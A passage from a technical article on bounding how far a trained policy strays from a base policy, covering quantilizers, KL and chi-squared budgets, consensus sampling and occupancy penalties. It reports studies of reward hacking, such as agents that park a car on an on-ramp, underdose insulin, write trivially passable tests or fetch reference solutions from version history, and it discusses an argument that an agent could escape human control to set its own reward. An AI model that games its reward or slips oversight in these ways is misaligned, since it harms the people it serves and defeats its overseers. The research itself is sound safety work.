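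However, the quantilizer never asks, and it would drop warnings as readily as the chi-squared penalty does. The guarantee limits the resulting harm. If the base assistant already empties a folder without warning 95% of the time, a quantilizer that always does so multiplies the expected harm by only 1/0.95.

This protection is much stronger than the KL divergence alone would guarantee. A 0.1-quantilizer has a divergence of ln 10, or 2.3 nats, from its base policy. If the base policy takes an action one time in a million, the quantilizer takes it at most 0.001% of the time, while some other policies with the same divergence take it 20% of the time.

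The method is easy to run by sampling when q is not too small. A developer can draw 1,000 answers and return a random one from the best 100. An answer's chance of being returned is at most its expected number of appearances among the 1,000 divided by 100, which is ten times its base probability. The cap stays at ten if the developer draws 10,000 answers and chooses from the best 1,000, whereas drawing more samples in best-of-N always raises the cap.

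### How much to optimise, and under what assumptions

Choosing q means trading proxy reward against possible hidden cost. If the proxy reward is normally distributed under the base policy, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the base policy has an expected hidden cost of 0.01, the guarantee works out as follows:

| q | Average proxy reward | Highest expected hidden cost | Guaranteed net reward |
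|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (base policy) | 0 | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| 10% | 1.75 | 0.10 | 1.65 |
| 3% | 2.27 | 0.33 | 1.93 |
| 1% | 2.67 | 1.00 | 1.67 |
| 0.1% | 3.37 | 10.00 | −6.63 |

The guarantee is best near 3% and falls quickly after that. A developer who underestimates the base policy's hidden cost will choose a q that is too small.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, examines when this reasoning applies. He treats the true reward as the proxy plus a hidden part, and assumes the hidden part is not too bad on average in the demonstrations. If the hidden part can be very negative but has a known upper limit, quantilizing gives the best guarantee. If it has a lower limit but no upper limit, either full optimisation or plain imitation does better. If it has neither limit, only exact imitation has any guarantee.

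The last case matters because a base policy's ordinary actions may sometimes do great harm but prevent just as much, leaving its record acceptable on balance. If the proxy measures neither effect, a quantilizer might keep the harmful actions and drop the ones that prevent harm. Carey's essay *When to use quantilization* considers unlimited gains and losses the right model for a fully general autonomous system, because its actions can have large and distant effects. For narrower tasks, the essay leaves the question to experiment.

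Carey's own experiments with quantilizers, on three simulated tasks with misleading proxies, had mixed results. A car was supposed to reach a finish line but earned proxy reward for being far to the right, a hopping robot earned it for leaning forward, and a pinball player could score by trapping the ball between two bumpers. Ordinary reinforcement learning exploited the proxy in all three tasks and did badly on the true objective. The quantilizers, which learned to imitate only the top-scoring demonstrations, did better than ordinary reinforcement learning on all three. Compared with a network that imitated all the demonstrations, however, they did clearly better only on the hopping task, at q = 0.01, and somewhat worse on the other two. The theoretical guarantee applied only to pinball, so the theory did not predict where quantilizing would help. The imitation may explain some of these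 results, since a network trained on a few hundred or thousand demonstrations only approximates a quantilizer.

Another objection is that a quantilizer multiplies the base policy's risk. *Explained simply quantilizers*, an introduction for general readers, calls the chance of extreme behaviour minuscule, which is true only if it was minuscule under the base policy. If the base model causes one disaster a day, a 0.1-quantilizer could cause ten, though this is far fewer than the earlier figure of almost 12,000 for a KL budget of 0.1 nats.

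The cap also limits useful discoveries. If the base model solves a hard problem once in 1,000 attempts, a policy trained under a cap of ten can solve it at most 1% of the time. Solving it every time requires a cap of at least 1,000, which could let a one-in-a-million disaster happen once in 1,000 attempts. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced Taylor's work, avoiding extraordinary strategies reduces both the benefits and the risks of highly capable AI. Where a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics, a developer can avoid part of this trade-off by sampling thousands of attempts and keeping a correct one, but each attempt must be harmless until it is checked.

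MIRI also lists repeated decisions as a weakness. A 0.1-quantilizer that chooses separately at each of ten steps can make a particular sequence of actions ten billion times as likely as it was under the base policy.

### Caps relative to several models

Copyright researchers arrived at the ratio cap independently, while looking for a way to let a model learn from protected works without reproducing them. *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023) compares the model with a "safe" model that has never seen a given protected work. A model is *k-near access-free* if, for every protected work and every prompt, its divergence from the safe model for that work is at most k bits. When the divergence is the logarithm of the largest probability ratio, the model is at most 2^k times as likely as the safe model to copy the work. The safe model would reproduce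 a long text only by an extremely unlikely coincidence, so copying remains very unlikely even if 2^k is in the thousands.

Vyas and colleagues also prove a version for KL, under the extra assumption that the log-ratio stays close to its average in all but a small fraction δ of outputs. This version adds δ to the bound on copying. If δ is 1%, the bound allows the model to copy up to 1% of the time, however unlikely the safe model was to do so, which is the same weakness that a KL budget has.

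To build such a model, one can split the data so that each protected work appears in only one half, train a model on each half, and give every output a probability proportional to the lower of the two models' probabilities. For any protected work, at least one of the two models was trained without it. The combined model gives any output at most 1/Z times the probability that this model gives it, where Z, the overlap between the two models, is the sum of the lower probabilities over all outputs. An overlap of 0.2 therefore caps the ratio at 5.

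The cap limits an output's probability only relative to the reference model's probability on the same prompt, so it protects only when the reference model's probability is low. Vyas and colleagues point out that if the prompt contains a protected text and asks for a copy, the safe model will copy it too, and they consider this acceptable. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) is more critical, and proves that near access-free models can still make verbatim copying possible, because the definition guarantees nothing across many prompts or for a prompt derived from a work's unprotected ideas. The equivalent problem for safety is a prompt that makes the base model itself likely to cause harm, since a cap of five times an already high probability gives no protection.

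*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) extends the idea to models that may be deliberately harmful. A developer has several models and believes that at least s of them are safe, without knowing which. In each round, the algorithm picks a model at random and draws an output from it. It then calculates the probability each model gives to that output, and accepts the output with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest values divided by the average of all of them. If it has accepted nothing after R rounds, it gives no answer.

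The chance of producing a particular output in one round equals the average of the s lowest probabilities the models assign it. This cannot exceed the output's average probability under any s of the models, including the s safest. Over R rounds, the risk of an unsafe output is therefore at most R times the average risk of the s safest models. This bound holds for every definition of "unsafe", however malicious the remaining models are.

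Greater safety means more refusals. With three models, two of them safe and overlapping by 0.2, the chance of no answer after R rounds is at most 0.9^R. Getting that bound below 1% takes 44 rounds, so the guarantee then allows up to 44 times the safe models' risk.

Kalai and colleagues tested consensus sampling on images with hidden messages. Two sources were ordinary samples from the image generator Janus-Pro-7B, and the third hid a made-up credit card number in each picture without visibly changing it. Choosing a source at random would give a compromised image a third of the time. Consensus sampling produced no compromised images in 30 prompts, and it refused 37% of the time with one round and never with four. Thirty prompts are too few to rule out an unsafe rate of up to 12%. The test was also easy, as the paper acknowledges by calling it a sanity check. The two safe sources were the same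 model, so they overlapped completely, and the third gave probability only to its own doctored images.

Separately trained language models can have very little overlap, because each spreads its probability over a vast number of differently worded answers. The overlap may shrink exponentially with the length of the text, in which case the algorithm would almost always refuse. Kalai and colleagues expect better results for short or tightly specified outputs, such as yes-or-no decisions and chemical formulas. The method should also work better against a backdoor planted in one model than against prompts that defeat the safety training of many models. A follow-up, *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025), tracks acceptance probabilities after failed rounds to identify models that are unsafe to sample from for a particular task.

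## Measuring deviation by action, by transcript or by visited states

A KL budget or a ratio cap limits only the kind of deviation that the developer measures. For an agent that takes 1,000 steps to finish a task, the developer can compare the trained and base policies one action at a time, by the probabilities they assign to whole transcripts, or by how much time they spend in each state. A limit that looks strict for single actions may barely restrict the outcome of the whole task.

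### How small deviations add up

A transcript records the task, each action, and each response from the environment, such as a tool's output. In the usual formal model, which *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) sets out for language models, the environment's responses depend on the history and the latest action but not on the policy's parameters. The probability of a transcript is therefore a product of action probabilities, which differ between the two policies, and environment probabilities, which don't. Dividing the trained policy's probability by the base policy's cancels the environment's part, and taking the logarithm turns the rest into a sum over steps. Averaging over the trained policy's transcripts gives the *chain rule*:

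$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{trained transcripts}\,\|\,\text{base transcripts}) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{trained}}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{KL}\big(\text{trained}(\cdot\mid h_t)\,\|\,\text{base}(\cdot\mid h_t)\big)\Big].$$

Here h_t is everything in the transcript before step t.

A divergence of 0.01 nats at one step is enough to move an even choice from 50% to 57%, which would be hard to notice in a log of actions. Over 1,000 such steps the divergence adds up to 10 nats, which is enough to raise the probability of a course of action from one in a million to 76%. No single step has to be unusual. For example, suppose a harmful plan consists of 20 steps, each of which the base policy takes half the time. The base policy completes the plan about once in a million attempts. A policy that always completes it has a transcript KL of 13.9 nats, or 0.014 nats per step if the transcript has 1,000 steps. To keep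 the KL of that transcript to 0.1 nats, the developer would have to limit the average step to 0.0001 nats, which is only enough to move an even choice to 50.7%.

Ratio caps multiply from step to step, as with the ten-step quantilizer. With a cap of 1.01 on each action, a sequence of 1,000 actions can become 1.01^1,000, or about 21,000, times as likely, so a one-in-a-million course of action could reach a probability of 2.1%. To keep the cap for the whole transcript at ten, a developer has to cap each step at 1.0023. Chi-squared limits compound similarly, because 1 + χ² multiplies from step to step. A limit of 0.01 at every step allows a chi-squared divergence of about 21,000 for the transcript, and the same one-in-a-million course of action could reach 14.5%.

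Developers often track the average KL per token, which doesn't show the total KL of a transcript. *TeamTR* (2026) shows that under a cap on the average KL per token, the KL of a whole message can be as large as the cap times the maximum message length. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), some systems divide the KL by the length of the text, partly because the total depends on how the software splits words into tokens. Dividing by length makes the total KL allowed grow with the transcript, so an average of 0.01 nats per token over 10,000 tokens allows 100 nats.

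An average also hides where the deviation occurs. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) considers training where the reward depends only on a final answer. Every token that departs from the base model adds to the penalty, so the policy can get the reward with the smallest penalty by changing the few answer tokens and not the reasoning. An agent's transcript could likewise look normal up to one decisive command.

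### How small changes in actions change outcomes

Suppose a controller moves a quantity up or down by one unit at each of 1,000 steps. The base policy chooses each direction half the time, and the trained policy chooses up 55% of the time. The divergence is only 0.005 nats per step. The quantity finishes 100 or more units above its starting point in fewer than one in 1,000 runs of the base policy, but in about half the runs of the trained policy.

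*Correlated Proxies*, by Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, describes a similar medical case, in which an agent gives insulin to simulated patients with type 1 diabetes. The simulator is approved by the US Food and Drug Administration. The true reward is a standard measure of the patient's health risk, while the proxy reward prioritizes the cost of insulin. One trained policy chose doses much as the base policy did, but was more likely to give slightly less insulin. These shortfalls accumulated, and typical glucose levels ended up far outside the healthy range.

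To detect this, one can compare *occupancy measures*. A policy's occupancy measure μ gives the share of time it spends in each state s while taking each action a:

$$\mu(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\mathbf{1}\{s_t=s,\ a_t=a\}\Big].$$

As before, γ is the discount factor, and multiplying by 1 − γ makes the shares sum to one. A policy's average reward is then the sum, over all state-action pairs, of μ(s,a) times the pair's reward.

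The KL between two occupancy measures is at most the discounted sum of the per-step KLs, because the transcript so far determines the current state and grouping transcripts cannot increase a KL. That sum is 1/(1−γ) times the discounted average per-step KL, so the occupancy KL can be up to 1/(1−γ) times that average. The glucose experiments used γ = 0.99, which gives a factor of 100.

### A guarantee from correlation

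Laidlaw and colleagues define reward hacking in terms of correlation because designers choose a proxy that tracks their goal in the situations they expect. They call a proxy *r-correlated* if its correlation with the true reward under the base policy is r > 0. To compute r, one standardises each reward using its mean and standard deviation under the base policy, then averages the product of the standardised rewards. The two rewards may differ by any amount in states the base policy never visits. The proxy is *hackable* if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the base policy does.

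In one traffic simulation, a few computer-controlled cars merge onto a highway among human drivers. The proxy reward is the average speed of all vehicles, and the true reward depends on commuting time. When people drive normally, a higher average speed comes with a higher true reward. But a policy that maximises average speed parks a car permanently on the on-ramp, so highway traffic flows freely while the cars behind the parked one never arrive.

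Their Theorem 5.1 limits how bad such a failure can be. Let g be the rise in average proxy reward over the base policy, in standard deviations of the proxy, and let σ be the standard deviation of the true reward, both under the base policy. Then

$$\frac{\text{rise in average true reward}}{\sigma} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\Big(g-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2(\mu_{\text{trained}}\,\|\,\mu_{\text{base}})}\Big).$$

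The proof subtracts r times the standardised true reward from the standardised proxy. Under the base policy, the remainder has mean zero and variance 1 − r². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, as in the chi-squared bound on average harm, its mean under the trained policy is at most √((1−r²)χ²). So r times the rise in the standardised true reward is at least the rise in the standardised proxy minus this bound, and dividing by r gives the theorem.

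With r = 0.8, a rise of one standard deviation in the proxy and a chi-squared divergence of 2, the true reward must rise by at least 0.19 standard deviations. With a divergence of 4, the theorem guarantees only that the true reward falls by no more than 0.25 standard deviations. If the trained policy does something the base policy never does, the divergence is infinite and there is no guarantee. Laidlaw and colleagues construct cases where a better policy exists but the bound can never be positive.

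Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, calculate the worst case over every true reward that has correlation r with the proxy. Their bound replaces the right-hand side with r·g − √(1−r²)·√(χ²−g²). In the two examples, it gives a rise of at least 0.20 and a fall of at most 0.24. The newer bound is tighter, but it certifies no additional policies as improvements, because both bounds are positive exactly when g exceeds √((1−r²)χ²).

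A developer has to estimate r without seeing the true reward everywhere, and a rare catastrophe can make that estimate badly wrong. Suppose the true reward normally varies with a standard deviation of 1, but a catastrophe with a base occupancy of one in a million scores −10,000. The proxy rates the catastrophe as average. A random sample of 10,000 state–action pairs has a 99% chance of missing it, and might show a correlation of 0.9. The actual correlation would be 0.09, because the catastrophe alone raises the true reward's standard deviation from 1 to 10. For g = 1 and a chi-squared divergence of 2, the bound of Liu and colleagues guarantees a gain of 0.46 with the sample's correlation and standard deviation, but allows a loss of 9.1 with the actual ones.

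### Why penalising actions gives no such guarantee

Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that almost no penalty on action distributions can support a similar bound. In their counterexample, an agent can move from a good state to a bad state but can never return, and the proxy scores the bad state higher. Two other states, where the proxy and the true reward agree, supply the correlation between the two rewards. Suppose γ = 0.999, the agent starts in the good state, and the probability of leaving that state is 0.1% per step under the base policy and 0.2% under the trained policy. The divergence is about 0.0004 nats per step while the agent is in the good state, but the discounted share of time in the bad state rises from about half to two-thirds.

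Moving γ closer to 1 and lowering both leaving probabilities to match can make the divergence per step arbitrarily small without changing the size of the shift towards the bad state. So for every f-divergence and every way of scaling it, there is an environment where some policy scores higher than the base policy on the penalised objective but lower on the true reward.

The result is narrow because the theorem's penalty is an average over steps, and the proof sets the discount factor after the designer has fixed the penalty. In the example, the discounted *sum* of the KLs stays near 0.13 nats however long the horizon is. That sum is an upper bound on the occupancy KL, so limiting it also limits how far the visited states can change. However, every harmless change in how the agent acts also counts toward that limit.

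### Training with a discriminator

Occupancy penalties are harder to use than action penalties because nobody can read a state's visiting frequency off the policy. The algorithm of Laidlaw and colleagues, ORPO (occupancy-regularized policy optimization), estimates it by repeating four steps:

1. Run the trained policy and the base policy to collect transcripts from each.
2. Train a second network, the discriminator, to tell which policy a state–action pair came from. A perfect discriminator's output would equal the logarithm of the ratio of the two occupancy measures.
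3. Subtract from the proxy reward a penalty that grows with the estimated ratio.
4. Update the policy on the adjusted reward with PPO.

They tested penalties in five environments: the traffic and glucose simulators, a simulated pandemic in which the agent sets the level of lockdown, a small chatbot, and a grid world in which a robot waters tomatoes. The pandemic proxy omits the political damage caused by restrictions. In the grid world, standing in a sprinkler makes every tomato look watered. For the chatbot, a reward model with 70 million parameters served as the proxy, and one with eight billion served as the true reward.

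Each policy was trained with five random seeds. The table gives the median true reward (higher is better) at the best coefficient for each penalty. Rewards for traffic and glucose are in thousands.

| Penalty | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Chatbot | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions, KL | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Actions, chi-squared | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
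| States, KL | −1.34 | −10.24 | −58.4 | – | 7.07 |
| States, chi-squared | −2.18 | −10.68 | −54.7 | – | 9.07 |
| States and actions, KL | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – | 6.86 |
| States and actions, chi-squared | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| Training on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – | 8.54 |

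The glucose results support the argument best. Neither action penalty beat the base policy at any coefficient, while the best occupancy penalty produced a policy that did almost as well as one trained on the true reward. In traffic, the choice between action and occupancy penalties mattered much less. Chi-squared on states alone did worse than both action penalties, and KL on states alone varied enormously between seeds. In the pandemic simulation, the best median came from KL rather than chi-squared, and every penalised policy did far worse than a policy trained on the true reward.

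For the chatbot, KL and chi-squared have similar medians, but the KL results vary more between seeds. When GPT-4o-mini compared the trained models' answers with the base model's, the chi-squared models won between 52% and 54% of the time. The KL models' win rates ranged from 12% to 54% because one of the five had learned to exploit the proxy.

These figures overstate how well all the penalties work, because the researchers chose each coefficient by looking at the true reward. In the glucose task, the chi-squared penalty on states and actions scored −47.5 with a coefficient of 0.01, but −127.0 with 0.001 and −113.3 with 0.05. Both the weaker and the stronger penalty left patients worse off than the base policy did.

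Laidlaw and colleagues clipped the penalty for each state–action pair to a fixed range because numerical errors otherwise stopped training. Clipping weakens protection against rare events, since a large enough proxy reward can outweigh a clipped penalty, just as it can outweigh a bounded divergence. Making the clipping limit ten times larger or smaller hardly changed the average reward in their experiments, but a one-in-a-million disaster would not show up in that average.

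### Later tests of occupancy penalties

Liu and colleagues reran ORPO in the same five environments and found that its policies still visited some states that the base policy never visits. They traced this to the discriminator, which had received too few updates to estimate the ratios well. Training it more thoroughly greatly reduced these visits. They detected none in the pandemic and glucose tasks, but say this may be because the discriminator cannot recognise rare events, which they leave as an open problem.

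They also prove that the discriminator's average error shrinks with the fourth root of the number of samples, so halving the error can take 16 times as much data. That average weights each state by how often the base policy visits it, so an error of 1,000 in the ratio for a one-in-a-million state adds only 0.001. Their method trains against the worst true reward that fits the assumed correlation, and it did better than ORPO on worst-case reward. However, they excluded trajectories that reached states the base policy never visits when computing those worst cases, and those trajectories matter most for catastrophes.

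In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) tested whether any weight on an occupancy penalty would rank a policy trained on the true reward above both a safe policy and a policy that exploited the proxy. They used four grid worlds, two kinds of policy and two divergences, which gave 16 combinations, and ran ten seeds of each. In nine combinations no seed had a suitable weight, and in only two did every seed have one. If the policy trained on the true reward is about as far from the safe policy as the exploiting policy is, a weight that suppresses the exploit also suppresses the improvement.

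That test ranked only three policies, so it does not rule out a penalty that achieves part of the improvement. It also helps explain why chi-squared did so well on the tomato-watering task in the earlier study. The base policy in that study had been trained on the true reward, took random actions 10% of the time, and was already close to good behaviour. Opryshko and colleagues also included a tomato-watering task, but their safe policy had learned in a version of the environment without the misleading object. A suitable weight existed for at most 30% of seeds.

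### Chatbots and agents

For a chatbot that answers one prompt with one reply, every f-divergence between two policies has the same value whether it is measured over actions or over visited states. Both policies receive the same prompts, so the ratio of their occupancies for a prompt and reply equals the ratio of the reply's probabilities. If each token counts as an action, the equality still holds for KL, with the discounted sum over tokens, because only one sequence of tokens leads to any given text. In this sense, the usual RLHF penalty is already an occupancy penalty.

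Laidlaw and colleagues expect the two measures to differ once language models hold long conversations or use tools. Whether they do depends on what counts as a state. If the state is the agent's entire context, including every tool output, only one history leads to it, so the environment's probabilities cancel and the two KLs match. They differ when the state describes the outside world, such as which files exist on a disk, because many transcripts lead to the same files.

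An occupancy penalty on the outside world would not penalize an agent for rewording its messages or reordering its work. Suppose useful training changes an agent's transcripts by 10 nats but changes the distribution of files it leaves behind by only 0.1 nats. A transcript budget would have to be 10 nats to allow this training, which would let the probability of a one-in-a-million outcome rise to 76%. A budget on the final files could be 0.1 nats, which would limit the probability of such an outcome to 1.2%.

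Recent work with language-model agents shows why outcomes deserve this attention. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) trained a Gemini model to summarise a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, and then to decide on the loan from the summary alone. They built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to describe the same finances in a gloomier tone for some nationalities and to base its decisions on that tone. In another task, the model wrote tests for a program and then the program itself, and it learned to write tests that were correct but so simple that poor code would pass. A gloomy sentence or an easy test is not unusual by itself, and the harm in each task came from how the first step affected the second.

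The coding agents in *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) found reference solutions during training by searching a project's version history, downloading its source from GitHub, or installing the published package. Programmers run such commands every day, so a penalty on each command's probability would have been small. A record of the files the agent had obtained would have shown that they included the solution.

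A measure based on visited states can miss a harmful action if the state description omits its effects or if the action is brief. A measure based on files, for example, would miss an email. Suppose the base policy sends a confidential document outside the company in one transcript in a million, and the trained policy does so in every transcript, always in a single step out of 1,000. The transcript KL is at least 13.8 nats. If the two policies otherwise spend their time alike, the KL between their occupancy measures, with all steps weighted equally, is only 0.013 nats. Chi-squared between the same occupancy measures is still large, at about 1,000. The occupancy KL would also be large if the state recorded that the document had left the company. If that remained true for half of each transcript, the KL would be 6.6 nats.

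Tests of occupancy penalties on tool-using language models are hard to find. *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026) measures the states such agents visit, but it does so to encourage exploration, penalising observations they have already seen. In one text game, the agent trained with that penalty finished in 8 steps, while the agent trained without it failed after 50 steps, with 31 of its actions having no effect.

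## When the base model only imitates the trusted policy

The upper bounds on the probability of rare actions apply when the base model is the trusted policy itself. In practice, developers usually train the base model to imitate people, and the imitation is imperfect. They can measure how far the trained policy is from the base model, but safety depends on how far it is from the people. Unlike ordinary distance, KL divergence doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality, so the trained policy can be far from the people even if both are close to the base model.

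Cohen and colleagues prove this with an example in which the trusted policy is a coin that never lands heads, and the base model and the trained policy are both coins that land heads 1% of the time. KL(trained || base) is then zero and KL(trusted || base) is 0.01 nats, but KL(trained || trusted) is infinite because the trained coin sometimes lands heads and the trusted coin never does. Replacing 1% with a smaller positive probability can bring KL(trusted || base) arbitrarily close to zero, but KL(trained || trusted) stays infinite.

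The gap also exists when every probability is positive. Suppose human technicians delete files once in a billion requests, the base model does so once in a thousand, and training raises the rate to 10%. The base model looks like an excellent copy of the technicians, with KL(trusted || base) at only 0.001 nats. The trained policy is 0.37 nats from the base model but 1.75 nats from the technicians. If the same limit of 0.37 nats had been measured from the technicians, the deletion rate could not have exceeded 2.3%.

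Imitation training does little to close this gap. It minimises the average of −ln base(a) over the demonstrators' actions, which equals the entropy of their behaviour plus KL(trusted || base). Like forward KL, this divergence is barely affected by actions that its first policy, here the trusted one, never takes.

### What an ideal imitator cannot rule out

Cohen and colleagues study an ideal imitator, a Bayesian one, to see whether better imitation and more data would solve the problem. It starts with a list of candidate models of the demonstrator, gives each a prior weight, updates the weights by Bayes' rule, and predicts with the weighted average, called the *mixture*. If the true model has prior weight w, the mixture gives every sequence of actions at least w times its true probability. The total KL(trusted || base) over any number of demonstrations is therefore at most ln(1/w), and the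 average per demonstration shrinks towards zero. But this guarantee covers only situations that the demonstrators reach.

The list and weights come from algorithmic information theory, where the *Kolmogorov complexity* K of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. In *Solomonoff induction*, the list contains every computable model, and a model with a program of ℓ bits has prior weight 2^−ℓ.

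Suppose the technicians have always archived old files. One program for predicting what they do is "archive", and another is "archive until the first request dated 2030, then delete everything". Both programs fit all records from before 2030 equally well, so more of these records can't change their relative weights. If the second program is 30 bits longer, it keeps about a billionth of the first one's weight. On the first request of 2030, the imitator gives deletion a probability of roughly one in a billion, even if no technician would ever do it. A policy that deletes everything from then on has a KL divergence of about 20.8 nats from the imitator and an infinite one from the technicians.

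Theorem 1 of the paper extends this from one bad habit to the pursuit of reward in general. Let E be an event that has just happened for the first time, let U be the reward function over the agent's whole lifetime, and let v be any target below the highest expected reward the agent could get. Some policy then has an expected reward above v and satisfies

$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{policy}\,\|\,\text{imitator}) \;\le\; \Delta\ln 2 \ \text{nats},\qquad \Delta = K(U)+K(E)+K(u)+d.$$

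The number u is v multiplied by the probability that the mixture gave to the history so far. The constant d is the length of the code for a search tree, Bayes' rule and a few conditional statements. The bound doesn't depend on how safely the demonstrators behaved or how long the agent will keep acting.

### The proof and its units

The proof begins with a program that searches for a policy with an expected reward above v. The program cannot calculate expected reward exactly, because that requires dividing by the probability of the history, which no finite computation gives exactly. But it can approach the value before division from below, so it needs only u, the target before division, to determine when to stop.

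Each program s on the imitator's list has a modified version, s′, which runs s until E happens and then runs the policy found by the search. The modified program is at most Δ bits longer, so its prior weight is at least 2^−Δ times that of s. The two programs make identical predictions until E happens, so the demonstrations leave the ratio of their weights unchanged. The original programs' weights sum to one, so the modified programs together hold at least 2^−Δ of the total weight.

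After E, every modified program predicts the reward-seeking policy, so the mixture gives each sequence of actions at least 2^−Δ times the probability that this policy gives it. The logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability to the mixture's is therefore at most Δ ln 2 for every sequence, and so is its average under the policy, which is the KL divergence. Near-optimal reward-seeking may have probability zero under the trusted policy, but its base probability p under the imitator is effectively at least 2^−Δ, and making it certain takes at most ln(1/p) nats of KL divergence.

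The October 2024 preprint states the bound as Δ/log 2. With base-2 logarithms, log 2 is 1 and the bound is Δ bits, which matches the proof. But the experiments measure KL in nats, and with natural logarithms the printed formula gives 1.44Δ where the proof gives 0.69Δ. The printed bound still holds, but it is about twice as loose as necessary. For a Δ of 100 bits, it allows 144 nats instead of 69.

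How worrying the theorem is depends on Δ, which the paper does not estimate. Code for planning and Bayesian inference could hardly fit in 29 bits, the equivalent of 20 nats. If Δ were 1,000 bits, or 125 bytes, the bound would be 693 nats. That is far above any budget for a single conversation, but the theorem covers the agent's whole lifetime. An agent allowed an average of 0.01 nats per token accumulates 693 nats in about 69,000 tokens, the length of a short novel. It could imitate the base model until E, then use the accumulated allowance to behave differently.

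### Why more data barely helps

The amount of training data can affect the bound only indirectly, through two of its terms. One is K(u), because the program must contain a number about as small as the history's probability, and a longer history has a smaller probability. Rounding keeps this number short. For a history with a probability of 2^−1,000,000, about 36 bits, plus a constant, are enough to put the target within 2% of the optimum. If the exponent is a thousand times larger, the number takes about 11 more bits, or less than 8 nats.

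The other term, K(E), can grow as experience accumulates, because simple events become precedented. Cohen and colleagues compare the simplest unprecedented event in the last month of your life with the simplest one in your second month. Their Proposition 2 shows that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The proof uses events of the form "this is step T". Some very large numbers, such as 2 to the power of 40, have short descriptions, so there is always a simple step number ahead.

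That step may be a long way off, which limits how much the proposition matters in practice. But the agent doesn't need to wait for it, because the current step is always unprecedented. Specifying any step number below a trillion takes only about 50 bits, or 35 nats. The paper's more practical analogy is self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

The theorem implies danger only if the behavior that earns near-maximal reward is harmful. Cohen and colleagues argue that an agent in the real world could secure maximal reward by escaping human control and setting its own reward. They assume that only unsafe strategies achieve near-maximal reward permanently, and that the agent is clever enough to find them. If the best policy under the reward is harmless, the theorem still shows that the constraint is weak, but it doesn't imply a disaster.

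In an online discussion of the paper, one reader questioned why imitation should be the weak point, since reinforcement learning also has difficulty with new situations. The reader argued that anyone who can extrapolate from past rewards to future rewards can probably extrapolate normal behaviour too. Another replied that rewards generalise further, because people can confidently reward winning a chess game or curing malaria even if they would not have taken the same steps themselves.

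The objection is right that, after a new event, a good imitator will typically still give most of its probability to normal behaviour. But the theorem depends on the small probability left for other behaviour, which is harmless when one samples from the imitator and becomes dangerous when an optimiser searches for behaviour that earns reward. The reply also strengthens the agent's position, since a reward that generalises well gives the agent a clear target in situations where the imitator's predictions of what people would do are uncertain.

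A cap on the probability ratio limits the damage better than a KL budget does, but it still lets the trained policy amplify the imitator's mistakes. If the imitator gives a forbidden action a probability of 1%, a 0.1-quantilizer built on it can take that action 10% of the time.

### A teacher who stops talking

The teacher-student experiment tests part of this argument on a real language model. Cohen and colleagues used the base version of Mixtral-8x7B, an open-weight model, both as the teacher's base policy and to write the student's replies. After each reply, a small sentiment classifier gave the teacher a reward between 0 and 1. Each conversation ended at 256 tokens. The teacher's network controlled how much of its remaining KL budget went to each token.

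With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then tended to say nothing too, and the classifier scored its empty replies as neutral, for a reward of 0.5 each. Empty messages take few tokens, so the teacher could collect many of these rewards, and it switched from double to single spacing to fit in more. With 10 nats, the teacher could not reliably keep the conversation empty, but it used almost the whole budget trying and had moderate success.

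Most of the divergence came in the first few replies. Once a transcript contains several empty turns, Mixtral itself predicts more of them, so staying silent adds little divergence. Similarly, the policy in the proof of Theorem 1 diverges a lot when it switches and hardly at all afterwards.

The researchers then doubled the length of the conversations to 512 tokens, kept the total budgets the same, and trained the agents further. The teacher's empty replies stayed about as frequent with 10 nats and became more frequent with 20, even though the divergence per token was half as large. This happened because more of the conversation came after the switch.

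GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of transcripts. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the model preferred the first teacher named. The margins of error are between 2 and 5 percentage points.

| Comparison | Better | More complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20-nat teacher against base model | 11.3% | 4.0% |
| 10-nat teacher against base model | 15.3% | 29.0% |
| 20-nat teacher against 10-nat teacher | 17.7% | 14.3% |

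The sample was small, with three agents on the larger budget and four on the smaller. The researchers discarded one of those four because it had not learned to earn much reward. But the direction of the effect is clear: more optimisation made the teaching worse.

It is less clear that imitation error caused the failure. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps saying nothing to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you". They infer that the agent, although within 10 nats of Mixtral, is probably more than 10 nats from the process that generated Mixtral's training data. This is plausible, but they could not measure that divergence, and the inference assumes that nearly all of the agent's conversations follow the pattern. If only half did, even a pattern found in one in a million real conversations would account for only 6.2 nats. Even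 if Mixtral were a perfect copy of its sources, a 20-nat budget would permit anything that happens in one conversation out of 485 million. Web text also contains broken transcripts and blank templates, so some of this silence may be accurate imitation.

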